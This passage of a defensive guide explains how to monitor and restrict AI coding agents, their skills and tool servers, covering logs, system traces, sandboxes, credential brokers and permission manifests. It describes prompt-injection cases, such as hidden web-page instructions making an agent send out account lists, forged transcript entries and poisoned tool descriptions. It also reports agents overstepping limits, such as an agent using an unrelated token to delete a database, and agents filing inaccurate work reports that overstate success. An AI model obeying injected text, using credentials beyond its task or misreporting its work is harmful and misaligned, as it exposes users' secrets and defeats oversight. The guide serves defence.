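An author who knows how a check works can also write a skill to pass it.

### Stars, downloads and badges

Most people do none of these checks and rely on what the registry shows, which for most skills includes little or no feedback from other users. Of the 65,175 ClawHub listings that Xiong and Zhang collected in June 2026, 78% had neither a star nor a comment, and fewer than 2% had any comments.

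Downloads are more common, with a median of 515 per listing, but they are hard to interpret. Permission Creep Scanner has 874 downloads, but ClawHub records only 32 installations, one of them current, and no stars. Xiong and Zhang warn that the installation counter misses some installations, so the gap between downloads and installations may be smaller than it appears. Even so, a download doesn't show that anyone used the skill, much less read its files.

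Popularity is at best a weak sign of good intent. On ClawHub, Pandey and colleagues found signs of malice in 4.6% of skills in the least-downloaded group they sampled and 2.0% in the most-downloaded group. On skillsmp, where they measured popularity by stars, the rate was 5.8% in the lowest group and 6.6% in the highest. Popular skills also tended to have riskier access on both registries, probably because they do more.

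Popular projects also contain honest mistakes. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills, and analysts upheld findings in 23 of those repositories. These included flaws that could let outside text control the agent's commands or disclose credentials.

Nearly every listing in Xiong and Zhang's collection (99.5%) had at least one automated review status, so a badge showing only that a skill was scanned gives almost no information about that skill. A clean result is somewhat more informative, but about a quarter of the skills that passed all three scanners still needed human review. Xiong and Zhang conclude that a badge is "not self-validating". *MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on three registries that advertise security checks.

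A scanner's warning is more useful than a clean badge because it gives the user something specific to check. If the scanner reports that a skill reads a password, the user can find the line that does so and decide whether the task requires the password.

Badges would be more useful if they included the evidence behind them. Xiong and Zhang want registries to show which version a review covered, when it happened, and whether a person or a program did it. Pandey and colleagues propose a signed profile of a skill's capabilities, tied to the exact files the assessor inspected. A user could then confirm that the assessment applied to the files they were about to install, although the signature wouldn't prove that the assessor had found everything.

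## Recording what an agent does while it runs

Once an add-on is in daily use, the user can keep four kinds of record of what it does with real files and credentials, and compare these records with what its author declared.

| Record | Who writes it | Can the agent alter it? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript of tool calls | The host | Usually, if it is a file in the user's account | What a command did besides print its output |
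| System trace of processes and files | A tracing program with administrator rights | Not from an ordinary account, if the log is out of reach | The user's request, and the content of encrypted messages |
| Log of network destinations | A proxy | Not if the proxy runs outside the agent's reach | Content, and connections that bypass the proxy |
| Log of a token's use | The service that accepts the token | Only if the token has rights over the log | Actions that don't use the token |

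### The host's transcript

The transcript is the only one of the four that contains both the user's request and the agent's commands, so it is the best place to find out why an agent did something. At OpenAI, when security software on an employee's machine reports unusual activity by Codex, an AI triage agent looks up the original request, the approvals and the tool results in Codex's logs. The security team then reviews the triage agent's analysis.

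However, the transcript, like the model's prompt, contains only a command and its output. If a script opens a file of keys and prints nothing about it, the transcript doesn't show that the file was opened.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps plain-text transcripts on the user's disk for 30 days by default. File permissions are their only protection, and any password that a command prints is saved in them. The agent's commands run under the user's account, so they can also change the transcripts. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all accepted a forged entry in a saved transcript as a message from the user when the session resumed. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite.

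A copy on another machine is safer. Claude Code and Codex can both export events to an outside log as the session runs, but both leave this off by default. Even after a user turns it on, the export may omit the details that a comparison needs:

- **Claude Code** exports the type of tool, whether the call succeeded and how long it took. Commands, file paths and the names of user-configured tool servers require one more setting, and command output requires another, according to Anthropic.
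- **Codex** exports approval decisions and tool results with a snippet of the output. It redacts the user's prompts by default, according to OpenAI.
- **Cline** exports commands and file paths only as hashes, so nobody can read the command from the log.

These defaults protect privacy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may contain personal data and tokens, which makes it a high-value target. But *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, Claude Code's default export doesn't record enough to determine whether a shell command opened a password file.

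Codex ignores any telemetry settings in a downloaded project's files. Claude Code ignores project settings that would turn telemetry export on or redirect it, but a project can still turn the export off unless the user or organisation has fixed that setting elsewhere. An organisation that relies on these logs should therefore manage the export settings centrally.

### Tracing processes and files

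A program opens files, starts other programs and connects to networks by making requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A system trace is a log of those requests. Many recent tracing tools use eBPF, which lets an administrator run small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel.

The tracer has to follow every program the agent starts, including those launched through the shell. If it traces only the agent's main process, it misses most of the operations that matter for security. Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), first traces the agent's process, then adds each child process as soon as it starts.

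*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines such a trace with the model's messages, which it captures before encryption. It links a message to later system events using which process started which, the timing, and shared details such as file names. In one test, an agent obeyed a hidden instruction on a web page to send the computer's list of accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed them to a second language model, which identified the attack.

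AgentSight can lose track of delayed effects. If an agent schedules a task, the operating system's scheduler may run it an hour later, and the scheduler isn't a child process of the agent. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling the files an agent writes, so that a program that later opens one can be linked to the original request. It traced both delayed attacks that the researchers tried: a scheduled task, and an instruction that one session saved and a later session followed. The researchers have not yet measured how often it misses a link or adds a false one. *Agent-Warden* (2026) also tracks links between processes and files, but it uses four fixed rules and doesn't try to infer what a prompt meant.

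The AgentSight and AgentLoupe teams both measured how much their tools slowed Claude Code on three kinds of task.

| Task | AgentSight, in its own paper | AgentSight, in the AgentLoupe paper | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code project | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The 8.0% slowdown adds eight seconds to a task that took 100. Differences of a percentage point or two mean little, because each figure averages only three or five runs. AgentLoupe even appeared to make compiling slightly faster when its labelling was switched off. The slowdown is therefore not a strong reason to avoid tracing, at least for tasks like these.

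Interpreting the trace is harder. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,047 agent sessions, averaging about 3,500 system events each. It tested ten attack detectors on the traces, on the application's records (the transcript and the list of tools), and on both together. The traces alone were useful for detecting attacks, and combining the two sources generally worked better than using either one. With each source, some attacks were hard to detect that the other revealed. For instance, a tampered tool server can steal credentials while returning a correct answer, so the transcript looks normal.

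The typical malicious session in this collection looked like the typical harmless one, even on the system measurements that best separated the two groups. The groups differed in the most extreme tenth of values, so someone who skims a trace for unusual activity will probably miss most attacks. King and colleagues ran each session in its own container, so they knew which events belonged to it. Their method doesn't yet cover agents that people start directly on a shared machine or use inside a code editor.

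Comparing files before and after a run takes fewer resources and can supplement other records. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) combines two logs of the agent's actions with file hashes taken before and after the run. A changed hash reveals an edit even if both logs missed it, but hashes can't show which files the agent read because reading a file doesn't change its hash.

### Destinations and tokens

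A network proxy is a program that receives other programs' requests and passes them on, so it can log where they go. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex includes one, but both the proxy and network access for commands are off by default. If a user turns on only network access, commands get unrestricted connections that don't pass through the proxy. With both on, the proxy covers commands and any programs they start, and Codex can export each decision to allow or deny a request.

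Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can log the destination but not the content. If the log lists a connection to a code-hosting site, the agent might have sent a bug fix to the user's own project or the user's keys to a stranger's project. Some proxies can decrypt traffic, but their logs may then contain every secret that passes through. A proxy that handles traffic from the agent's commands may also miss connections made by a separate tool server.

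The service that accepts a token can log each request that uses it, usually with the time, the action and the sender's network address. Of the four records, only this one still captures the token's use after a thief copies it to another machine. The level of detail varies. Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, logs administrative actions by default but records when individual stored files are read only if the customer enables this.

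Provider logs often don't show whether an agent or its user took an action, because both use the same credentials. When a developer starts a Claude Code session, Anthropic also attributes the agent's commands and file edits to that developer in the exported events. If the agent had a separate token, the provider's logs would show which of them acted.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a key or password that gives access to nothing and that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Its owner leaves it where a thief would look, such as a settings file, and sets up an alert for any attempt to use it. The fake keys in a test run work in a similar way, but a decoy stays in place during real work. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on making decoys more convincing, points out that even if nobody noticed the theft, use of the stolen decoy can reveal the attacker's infrastructure.

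*PHANTOM* also describes any interaction with a decoy as an unambiguous policy violation. That is too strong for agents, which may try a key they find while working on a legitimate task. The PocketOS agent did this with a token from an unrelated file. If that token had been a decoy, the company would have received an alert and kept its database, but the alert would not have shown whether a thief, an injected instruction or the agent's own error was responsible. An alert for reading a decoy is even weaker evidence of a violation, because an agent looking for a setting may open every file in a folder.

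A lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing leaked. A thief may use only the real keys, or may recognise a decoy because it lacks the names and settings of the organisation's real credentials.

Honeywords apply the same idea to logins. A website stores several decoy passwords beside each real one, so anyone who steals the list risks setting off an alert by logging in with a decoy. Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed this in 2013. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) reports that no major login platform had adopted it by 2025, and lists integration and reliability among the unsolved problems.

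### The agent's own account

When a task ends, the agent normally writes a summary for the user. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with tool-call logs from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. A summary referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the summary could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the type of each action.

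A good summary leaves out routine steps, so these figures aren't evidence of deception. But someone who reads only the summary can't tell whether the omitted actions included opening a password file. The further an agent departed from its original plan, the more closely its summary resembled that plan, even though an accurate account matters most in those cases.

Agents' summaries also contain errors. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the session records and found that 162 (37%) made at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not fully support. In one session from the same collection, an agent said it had fixed a database's missing tables, but its code discarded every instruction for creating them. The user discovered this when the same errors came back.

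When Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after a challenge, 69% overstated the success of the work, so the 37% doesn't measure how often agents misreport the files or secrets they used. The study does show the value of checking a report against the records. A detector that did this scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports.

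A monitoring skill that tells the agent to log its own actions depends on the model following those instructions, and injected text that misleads the agent can also tell it to leave something out. Other tools in the session can edit the log afterwards, and the skill can't record what a script does after it starts. A hook is somewhat better because the host runs it automatically, but the agent may still be able to change the hook's script and log. A record made outside the agent is stronger evidence because a mistaken or hijacked agent doesn't write it and can't easily alter it.

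### Comparing one run with the declaration

Suppose the author of the invented `weekly-report` skill has added the missing token to its header. A user runs the skill once with all four records switched on and checks the dashboard's log again the next day.

| Declared action | Recorded action | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Run a program | Transcript: `python report.py`. Trace: Python also started `git`. | Why does an upload need `git`? |
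| Read files | Trace: the script opened the sales report and the user's saved cloud login. | Does the script use the login, or did a library look for it automatically? |
| Read the dashboard token | Dashboard's log: one upload from the user's machine, and a request from an unknown address at 3 a.m. | Who else has the token? |
| Send data over the network | Proxy: the dashboard and one unfamiliar address. | Who runs that address, and what did the script send? |
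| Write files | Trace: no file written. | Is the permission out of date, or did this run not need it? |

The trace contains no event for reading the token because a program can read its environment variables from its own memory without calling the kernel. The dashboard's log is therefore the best evidence of how the token was used.

The script could have opened the cloud login file and connected to the unfamiliar address to steal the login, or the activity could come from two ordinary libraries, one that searches for saved logins and one that checks for updates. The user can use the order of events to help tell which. If the connection closed before the script opened the login file, the script can't have sent the file's contents over it. If the connection was still open, the user can check the cloud provider's log for unexpected use of the login. The request at 3 a.m. might come from a colleague's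 scheduled job, but it's sensible to replace the token unless someone confirms that.

### What a clean record establishes

If every row had matched, the user would know that the recorders logged no undeclared action during that run. This is strong evidence for some narrow questions. For example, a complete trace with no network connections shows that the script and its child processes sent nothing directly to another machine during the run. But the script could still have saved a secret in a folder that another program uploads later, and it may behave differently next week.

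The evidence also depends on the log being intact. Nian and colleagues rank logs by their protection, from weakest to strongest: none, accepting only additions, linked hashes, and digital signatures. In a log with linked hashes, each entry depends on the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links after it. In their tests, checking actions before they ran and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident log with separate fields for the action the model proposed, the command that ran and its effects, so a reviewer can see where they differ.

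This protection doesn't help if an event never reached the log. Nian and colleagues note that a gap can mean either that a step didn't happen or that nothing recorded it. In Claude Code, for example, a faulty login script for the log server can stop the export for a whole session, leaving the log as empty as if nothing had happened. Anthropic advises administrators to submit a prompt after setting up the export and check that it arrives. Users can test the other records the same way, by having the agent open a harmless file or contact a known address and then looking for that event in the log.

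## Limits enforced outside the agent

A log may show that a script sent out a password, but only after the password has leaked. To prevent the leak, a program outside the agent must be able to block the script while it runs.

A declaration becomes a limit in three steps. The author lists what the add-on needs in terms that software can check, such as "uses the network". The user adds the details, such as which network address it may use. Then a program outside the agent, usually the operating system, blocks everything that isn't on the list. Few add-ons come with a usable list, so for now users mostly have to set limits by hand, by restricting which environment variables, files and network addresses the agent's commands can use and what each access token permits.

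### A cleaned environment

A secret is easiest to protect when the agent's programs never receive it. Apache Magpie is a framework for running agents on sensitive material, such as unpublished security reports. According to its *Secure agent setup*, users start Claude Code through a small script that removes environment variables resembling credentials. The agent's commands then can't inherit a cloud key that the user added to a startup file and forgot.

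Codex's default filter can miss a password in `DATABASE_URL`, but the user can have Codex pass on only the variables they list, as OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* explains. In Claude Code, the user can name variables for the host to remove before each sandboxed command runs.

In the cloud version of Codex, setup scripts can use secrets and the network to install what the project needs. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, according to OpenAI. The agent can't leak a secret that has been removed, but it also can't do work that needs that secret, such as querying a private database.

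### Restricted files

Removing secrets from environment variables does not protect passwords stored in files, which need a sandbox. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox gives each command its own view of the file system, without the blocked files. On macOS, the operating system stops the command from opening them. On both systems, the same limits apply to every program the command starts.

The table compares the defaults of Claude Code as of October 2026, Codex as of June, and a third command-line agent, described in Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*.

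| Host | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, once the user turns the sandbox on | Commands can read nearly the whole computer, but write only to the project and a temporary folder | The list of allowed domains starts empty, and a new domain needs approval |
| Codex | Commands can write only to the project and temporary folders | Off |
| Cortex Code | Commands can read and write the working folder, and can also use the folder of installed skills | A command that needs a domain outside the list goes through normal approval |

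By default, Claude Code protects files from changes much better than from reading. A sandboxed command can open the user's SSH keys and saved logins unless the user blocks access to them. One setting keeps commands out of the home folder but leaves the project open. Codex users can set similar limits with permission profiles. *Codex Permission Profiles*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes the feature as an early release. A sample profile in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets commands write to the project but blocks every file ending in `.env`, where many projects keep their keys.

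These limits don't cover everything in a session. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands, so Claude Code's own file-reading tool can still open a file the sandbox blocks unless a separate permission rule blocks it too. Apache Magpie sets both the sandbox restriction and the permission rule. Tool servers and hooks also run outside the sandbox. To put these behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or similar enclosure. Anything the user puts in the container is still exposed. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can steal whatever is inside, including Codex's own login.

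A sandbox also has to protect its own settings, or a command could loosen the limits for the next session. Claude Code blocks sandboxed commands from changing its settings files, skills and hooks, even inside the project. Codex makes its settings folder read-only, along with the folder where Git keeps a project's history.

Claude Code has two fallbacks that can let a command run outside its sandbox. If a component of the sandbox is missing, commands run unsandboxed by default. And if a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may request a retry outside it. The user normally has to approve the retry, but a rule that always allows the command also approves the retry. Someone with such a rule for `python report.py` might therefore see no prompt when the script runs again with full access. Anthropic documents one setting that makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start and another that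 turns off the retries, and anyone who relies on the sandbox to protect secrets needs both.

### Allowed network addresses

In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the network only through a proxy on the same machine, which checks the name of each destination against the user's list. The check is the same whichever program makes the request.

Blocking particular commands is much weaker than limiting which addresses the agent can reach. If users forbid `curl`, for example, Python can still send the same request. Apache Magpie blocks several such commands but describes these rules as advisory, useful against careless mistakes and crude injections. It treats the list of allowed addresses as the real control.

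A list of allowed addresses can still let data leak. The proxy relies on the name that the program supplies and by default doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't check what a command is sending. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com`, where anyone can open an account, can create a route for leaks.

File and network limits depend on each other. If a sandbox limits only file access, a command can send out anything it can still read. If it limits only network access, a command can change a program or startup file that later runs outside the sandbox, where the network is open.

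OpenAI says it requires its own staff to run Codex in a sandbox, allows connections to the destinations it expects, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An individual can build a similar list of allowed addresses by starting with none and adding each one when a task first needs it.

### Narrow and short-lived tokens

A token's scope still applies after the token leaves the machine, when a sandbox can no longer help. The best token for the invented `weekly-report` skill would permit only uploads to one dashboard. A thief could then add false reports but couldn't read or delete the real ones. Railway would have refused the PocketOS deletion if the token used for it had been limited to web domains.

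An expiry time limits how long a stolen token works. If the dashboard's token lasts an hour, a copy is useless after that, but an agent that finds it sooner can still misuse it. Some program also has to keep issuing new tokens, and it needs a lasting login to issue them. That login must stay out of the agent's reach, or the agent could issue itself tokens at any time.

### Using a secret without seeing it

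A credential broker is a program that holds a secret and adds it to approved requests, so the model and the commands it runs never have the real value. Claude Code's sandbox includes a credential broker, and Anthropic calls this feature masking.

Suppose the user masks `DASHBOARD_TOKEN` and allows it to be sent only to the dashboard. When `report.py` reads the variable, it gets a placeholder, which it puts in its upload request. The proxy decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request to the dashboard. If the script prints the variable, only the placeholder enters the model's prompt, and it would be useless to a thief who copied it.

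The user has to set this up carefully. The proxy must decrypt traffic, which is still an experimental feature. If the user masks a variable without naming a destination, the proxy inserts the real token in requests to every allowed domain. Files are harder to mask than variables. On macOS, Claude Code blocks a masked file completely, so a program that needs the login inside it stops working. On Linux, the user can mask just part of a file by giving a pattern that matches the secret, but if the pattern matches nothing, the whole file stays readable by default.

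A password vault is a looser limit. *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now* (Gold, 2026) describes commands that fetch secrets from a vault by name. This usually keeps the values out of the prompt, but the commands receive the real secrets, and Gold's agents can read the values if they need to.

Hiding a secret from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with the access the secret gives. Gold points out that an agent with full control of a production server can wipe the server without seeing the key that let it in. A broker would have made little difference at PocketOS if it had approved requests to Railway, because the deletion was one of those requests. Brokers work best with narrowly scoped tokens, since the broker keeps the token from being copied and the scope limits what each request can do.

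### Four layers in one set-up

Apache Magpie combines several of these limits for Claude Code and documents what each one leaves open.

| Layer | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned environment | Commands inheriting keys and tokens | Secrets in files |
| File sandbox | Commands reading outside the project | The agent's own file tools |
| Tool permissions | File tools opening saved logins, and some commands by name | The same action through another program |
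| Forced confirmation | Publishing anything without a "yes" | A "yes" from someone who hasn't read the request |

No layer protects a secret saved in the project itself, because the agent has to read the project to do its work. The documentation's remedy is to keep secrets out of the project.

The weakest point is the exception for GitHub's command-line program, which Magpie runs outside the sandbox because the program needs the user's login. This keeps the login file closed to the agent and to sandboxed commands, but the file and network limits don't apply to the GitHub program. Magpie instead relies on a person to confirm the program's actions. That is a weak defence for a program that can publish private files, because few people in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command.

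Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, also argue for layered defences. They listed 23 kinds of attack on tool servers and found that none of 12 existing defences covered more than 34% of them. This supports using more than one defence, but it gives little indication of how much risk each removes, because the percentages count rare and common attacks equally. The 91% coverage they give for their own combined design is theoretical.

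### Manifests for tool servers

AgentBound, built by Bühler and colleagues, turns a tool server's declared capabilities into enforced limits. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the general capabilities it needs. When the server starts, the user fills in the specifics, such as which folder it may read or which site it may contact. AgentBound then runs the server in a container that has access only to what the user specified.

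In the researchers' code-documentation example, the user lets the file server read the code and write one README file, and lets the web server contact one documentation site. If a poisoned tool description contains instructions to erase the code and send a copy to another site, the model may follow them, but the file server can't overwrite the code and the web server can't reach the other site.

Hardly any servers come with a manifest, so the researchers had language models write them from the source code of 296 popular servers. According to these manifests, 83% of the servers use the network, 80% read environment variables and 74% read files. Because most servers need the same few permissions, the general list does little to narrow access. Most of the protection comes from the specific details that the user adds.

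The researchers report that developers judged 80.9% of the manifests correct. They sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 71 didn't reply. Of the other 25, 17 accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four hadn't decided. The percentage is 17 out of the 21 who decided. With so few answers, the true share could plausibly be from about 60% to 92%, and developers who answer such requests may not be typical.

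In a second check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of these servers and compared them with the generated ones. They agreed on 96.5% of individual entries, but only 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched completely. Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities the models had left out. When manifests are enforced, an omission is the safer kind of error because, as with Android apps, people notice the resulting failure.

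In tests, the container stopped all nine attacks that tried to exceed the server's permissions. It added an average of 0.6 milliseconds to each operation on a Mac and 0.29 milliseconds on Linux. Starting a server took roughly 0.1 to 0.4 seconds longer, a small delay for a program that usually runs for a whole session.

AgentBound relies on a model's judgement only when a model writes the manifest. After that, a container and a firewall enforce the limits, and no wording in a tool description can change them.

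### Manifests for skills

*SkillGuard* applies the same idea to skills, but it also relies on a model's judgement while the skill runs. Checking a tool call against the skill's manifest is simple when the call opens a named file, but harder when it runs a shell command, because a command like `python report.py` doesn't show what the script does. A second model therefore reads the command and any project scripts it mentions, and estimates which permissions they need. A wrong estimate can allow a harmful script to start.

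The researchers tested this on 50 skills with hostile instructions added, using Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Contextual injections, which resemble an ordinary step in the skill's work such as making a backup, succeeded in 35.3% of runs without the system and 20.7% with it. For cruder instructions, the success rate fell from 36.7% to 18.0%. The system increased token use by 24.7% on average, which raises what the user pays for the model.

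| Host | Contextual injections that succeeded | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 39 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Codex CLI | 12 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Claude Code | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

The average combines very different results across hosts. Gemini CLI accounts for 27 of the 31 attacks that still succeeded. Claude Code had little room to improve, partly because it often refused suspicious instructions and partly because it failed more of the ordinary tasks.

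The share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 87.1% to 80.6%. The whole loss came from Codex, which finished 40 of 41 tasks without the system and 32 with it. The researchers suggest that the manifests lacked some permissions that Codex needed for legitimate work.

The test may understate the protection because it automatically approved every request that the manifest covered, and a careful user would have refused some. It probably overstates the protection against a dishonest skill author. The researchers wrote the manifests from clean versions of the skills, but an attacker who wrote both the skill and its manifest could declare whatever the attack needed. The results apply best when someone other than the skill's author writes or reviews the manifest.

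### What the permitted access still allows

The recorded run of `weekly-report` left doubts about a saved cloud login, an unfamiliar address and the dashboard token. A user could run the skill under tight limits. The script can read only its own folder and the folder of sales reports, so it can't reach the cloud login. It can contact only the dashboard, so the connection to the unfamiliar address fails. It receives a placeholder instead of the dashboard token and therefore has no real token to pass on. The real token permits only uploads. If the script needs one of these things for a legitimate reason, it will stop with an error that the user can investigate.

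Even so, the skill can upload the wrong report, such as last year's file or a draft with confidential salaries, or change the figures before sending them. An injected instruction in one of the files could cause any of these errors. They all use the same folder, address and token that the skill needs for its real job, so none of the limits blocks them.

Both research systems ran into this problem. One test of *SkillGuard* gave an email skill a hostile instruction to forward every message in the inbox to one address. The manifest permitted this because forwarding mail takes the same permissions as sending it. Bühler and colleagues could not stop a poisoned description containing instructions for the model to redirect payments made through another server, because the payment tool was still acting within its permissions.

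Narrower access limits reduce the problem. The user could copy this week's report to an otherwise empty folder and give the skill access only to that folder. This would stop the skill from uploading the wrong file, but not from altering the figures, so a person would still have to check the report. If the dashboard held each upload as a draft until someone published it, that person could check it while a mistake was still easy to undo.

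### What limits cost in usefulness

Gold argues against tight limits. With access to production systems, Gold's agents can investigate an outage, read the logs, deploy a fix and check that it worked. Without that access, Gold has to do those steps by hand. Gold compares giving agents access to giving it to a new colleague who might fall for a phishing email. Gold also calls the assumption that agents will always need tight controls "a bet against continued dramatic improvements in the models".

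A sandbox can also stop ordinary programs from working. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from it, even to an allowed address, because they don't send their traffic through the proxy. Users usually solve this by exempting the program from the sandbox. An exempted program runs with the user's full access, so a sandbox with enough exemptions protects very little.

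Gold's trust in the models is harder to assess because it rests on personal experience. It is also conditional, as Gold uses only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, keeps the strongest for hard problems, and says that opening an unknown GitHub project with this much access would be "a very bad idea". Gold runs the agents in containers partly because they sometimes delete the wrong folder, a mistake that better resistance to injected text would not prevent.

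Limits can also save work by reducing the number of approval prompts. In one mode of Claude Code's sandbox, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic says this drastically reduces the number of prompts. In OpenAI's sample of its own Codex use, most actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Users may also give more attention to the prompts that remain.

Running an agent with fewer prompts is only as safe as the limits enforced outside it. With prompts off and Claude Code's settings otherwise at their defaults, a command can read the user's SSH keys without anyone knowing, and only the list of allowed network addresses stops it from sending them elsewhere. Users should block commands from reading the files that hold their credentials before accepting fewer prompts.

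For routine coding, a sandbox probably saves more time than it takes, since most of the work needs only the project and a few download sites. Gold's argument is strongest for emergencies, where the agent needs broad access and nobody can predict what it will need to reach. Even then, a user can issue a token for that incident and let it expire afterwards.

### Checking that a limit is active

A setting can fail silently, for example because of a misspelt path or a missing component. Users can test for this with dummy data that would be harmless if leaked.

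Before starting the agent, the user creates a text file in the home folder, outside the project, containing the word "dummy", and sets an environment variable such as `LIMIT_TEST_TOKEN` to the same word. The user should confirm in an ordinary terminal that the file opens, the variable is set and a harmless public page loads. Otherwise a broken internet connection could look like a working limit.

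| Request to the agent | Result if the limit is active |
|---|---|
| Print the dummy file with a shell command | "No such file or directory" on Linux, "Operation not permitted" on macOS |
| Open the same file with the file-reading tool | The host refuses |
| Print the dummy variable with a shell command | Nothing, or a placeholder if the user masked it |
| Fetch a page from an address that isn't allowed with a shell command | An error, or a prompt that the user declines |

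With Claude Code's default settings, the first test will print the word, because the sandbox leaves most files readable. Asking the agent to create an empty file in the home folder is a better test of the defaults, since that should fail.

The agent has to run the test commands itself, because commands that the user types at Claude Code's own shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. Anthropic also advises users to decline if the agent offers to retry a failed command without the sandbox. The evidence is the command's output rather than the model's description of it. If the model declines to run a command, that reflects the model's own behavior, and the limit remains untested.

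The `codex sandbox` command runs any program under the limits of Codex's sandbox, so the user can try to open the dummy file without involving the model. The security company ControlPlane offers a free program, *sandbox-probe*, that automates a wider search. It runs inside a sandbox and lists what it can reach, but it doesn't guard against an agent that alters its results.

Each test covers only the rule it triggers. Codex's name filter will remove `LIMIT_TEST_TOKEN` but may miss a password stored under another name, so the dummy secret should have a name like the real one's. The file test is also worth repeating through every tool server that can open files, because a server may run outside the sandbox that blocked the shell command.
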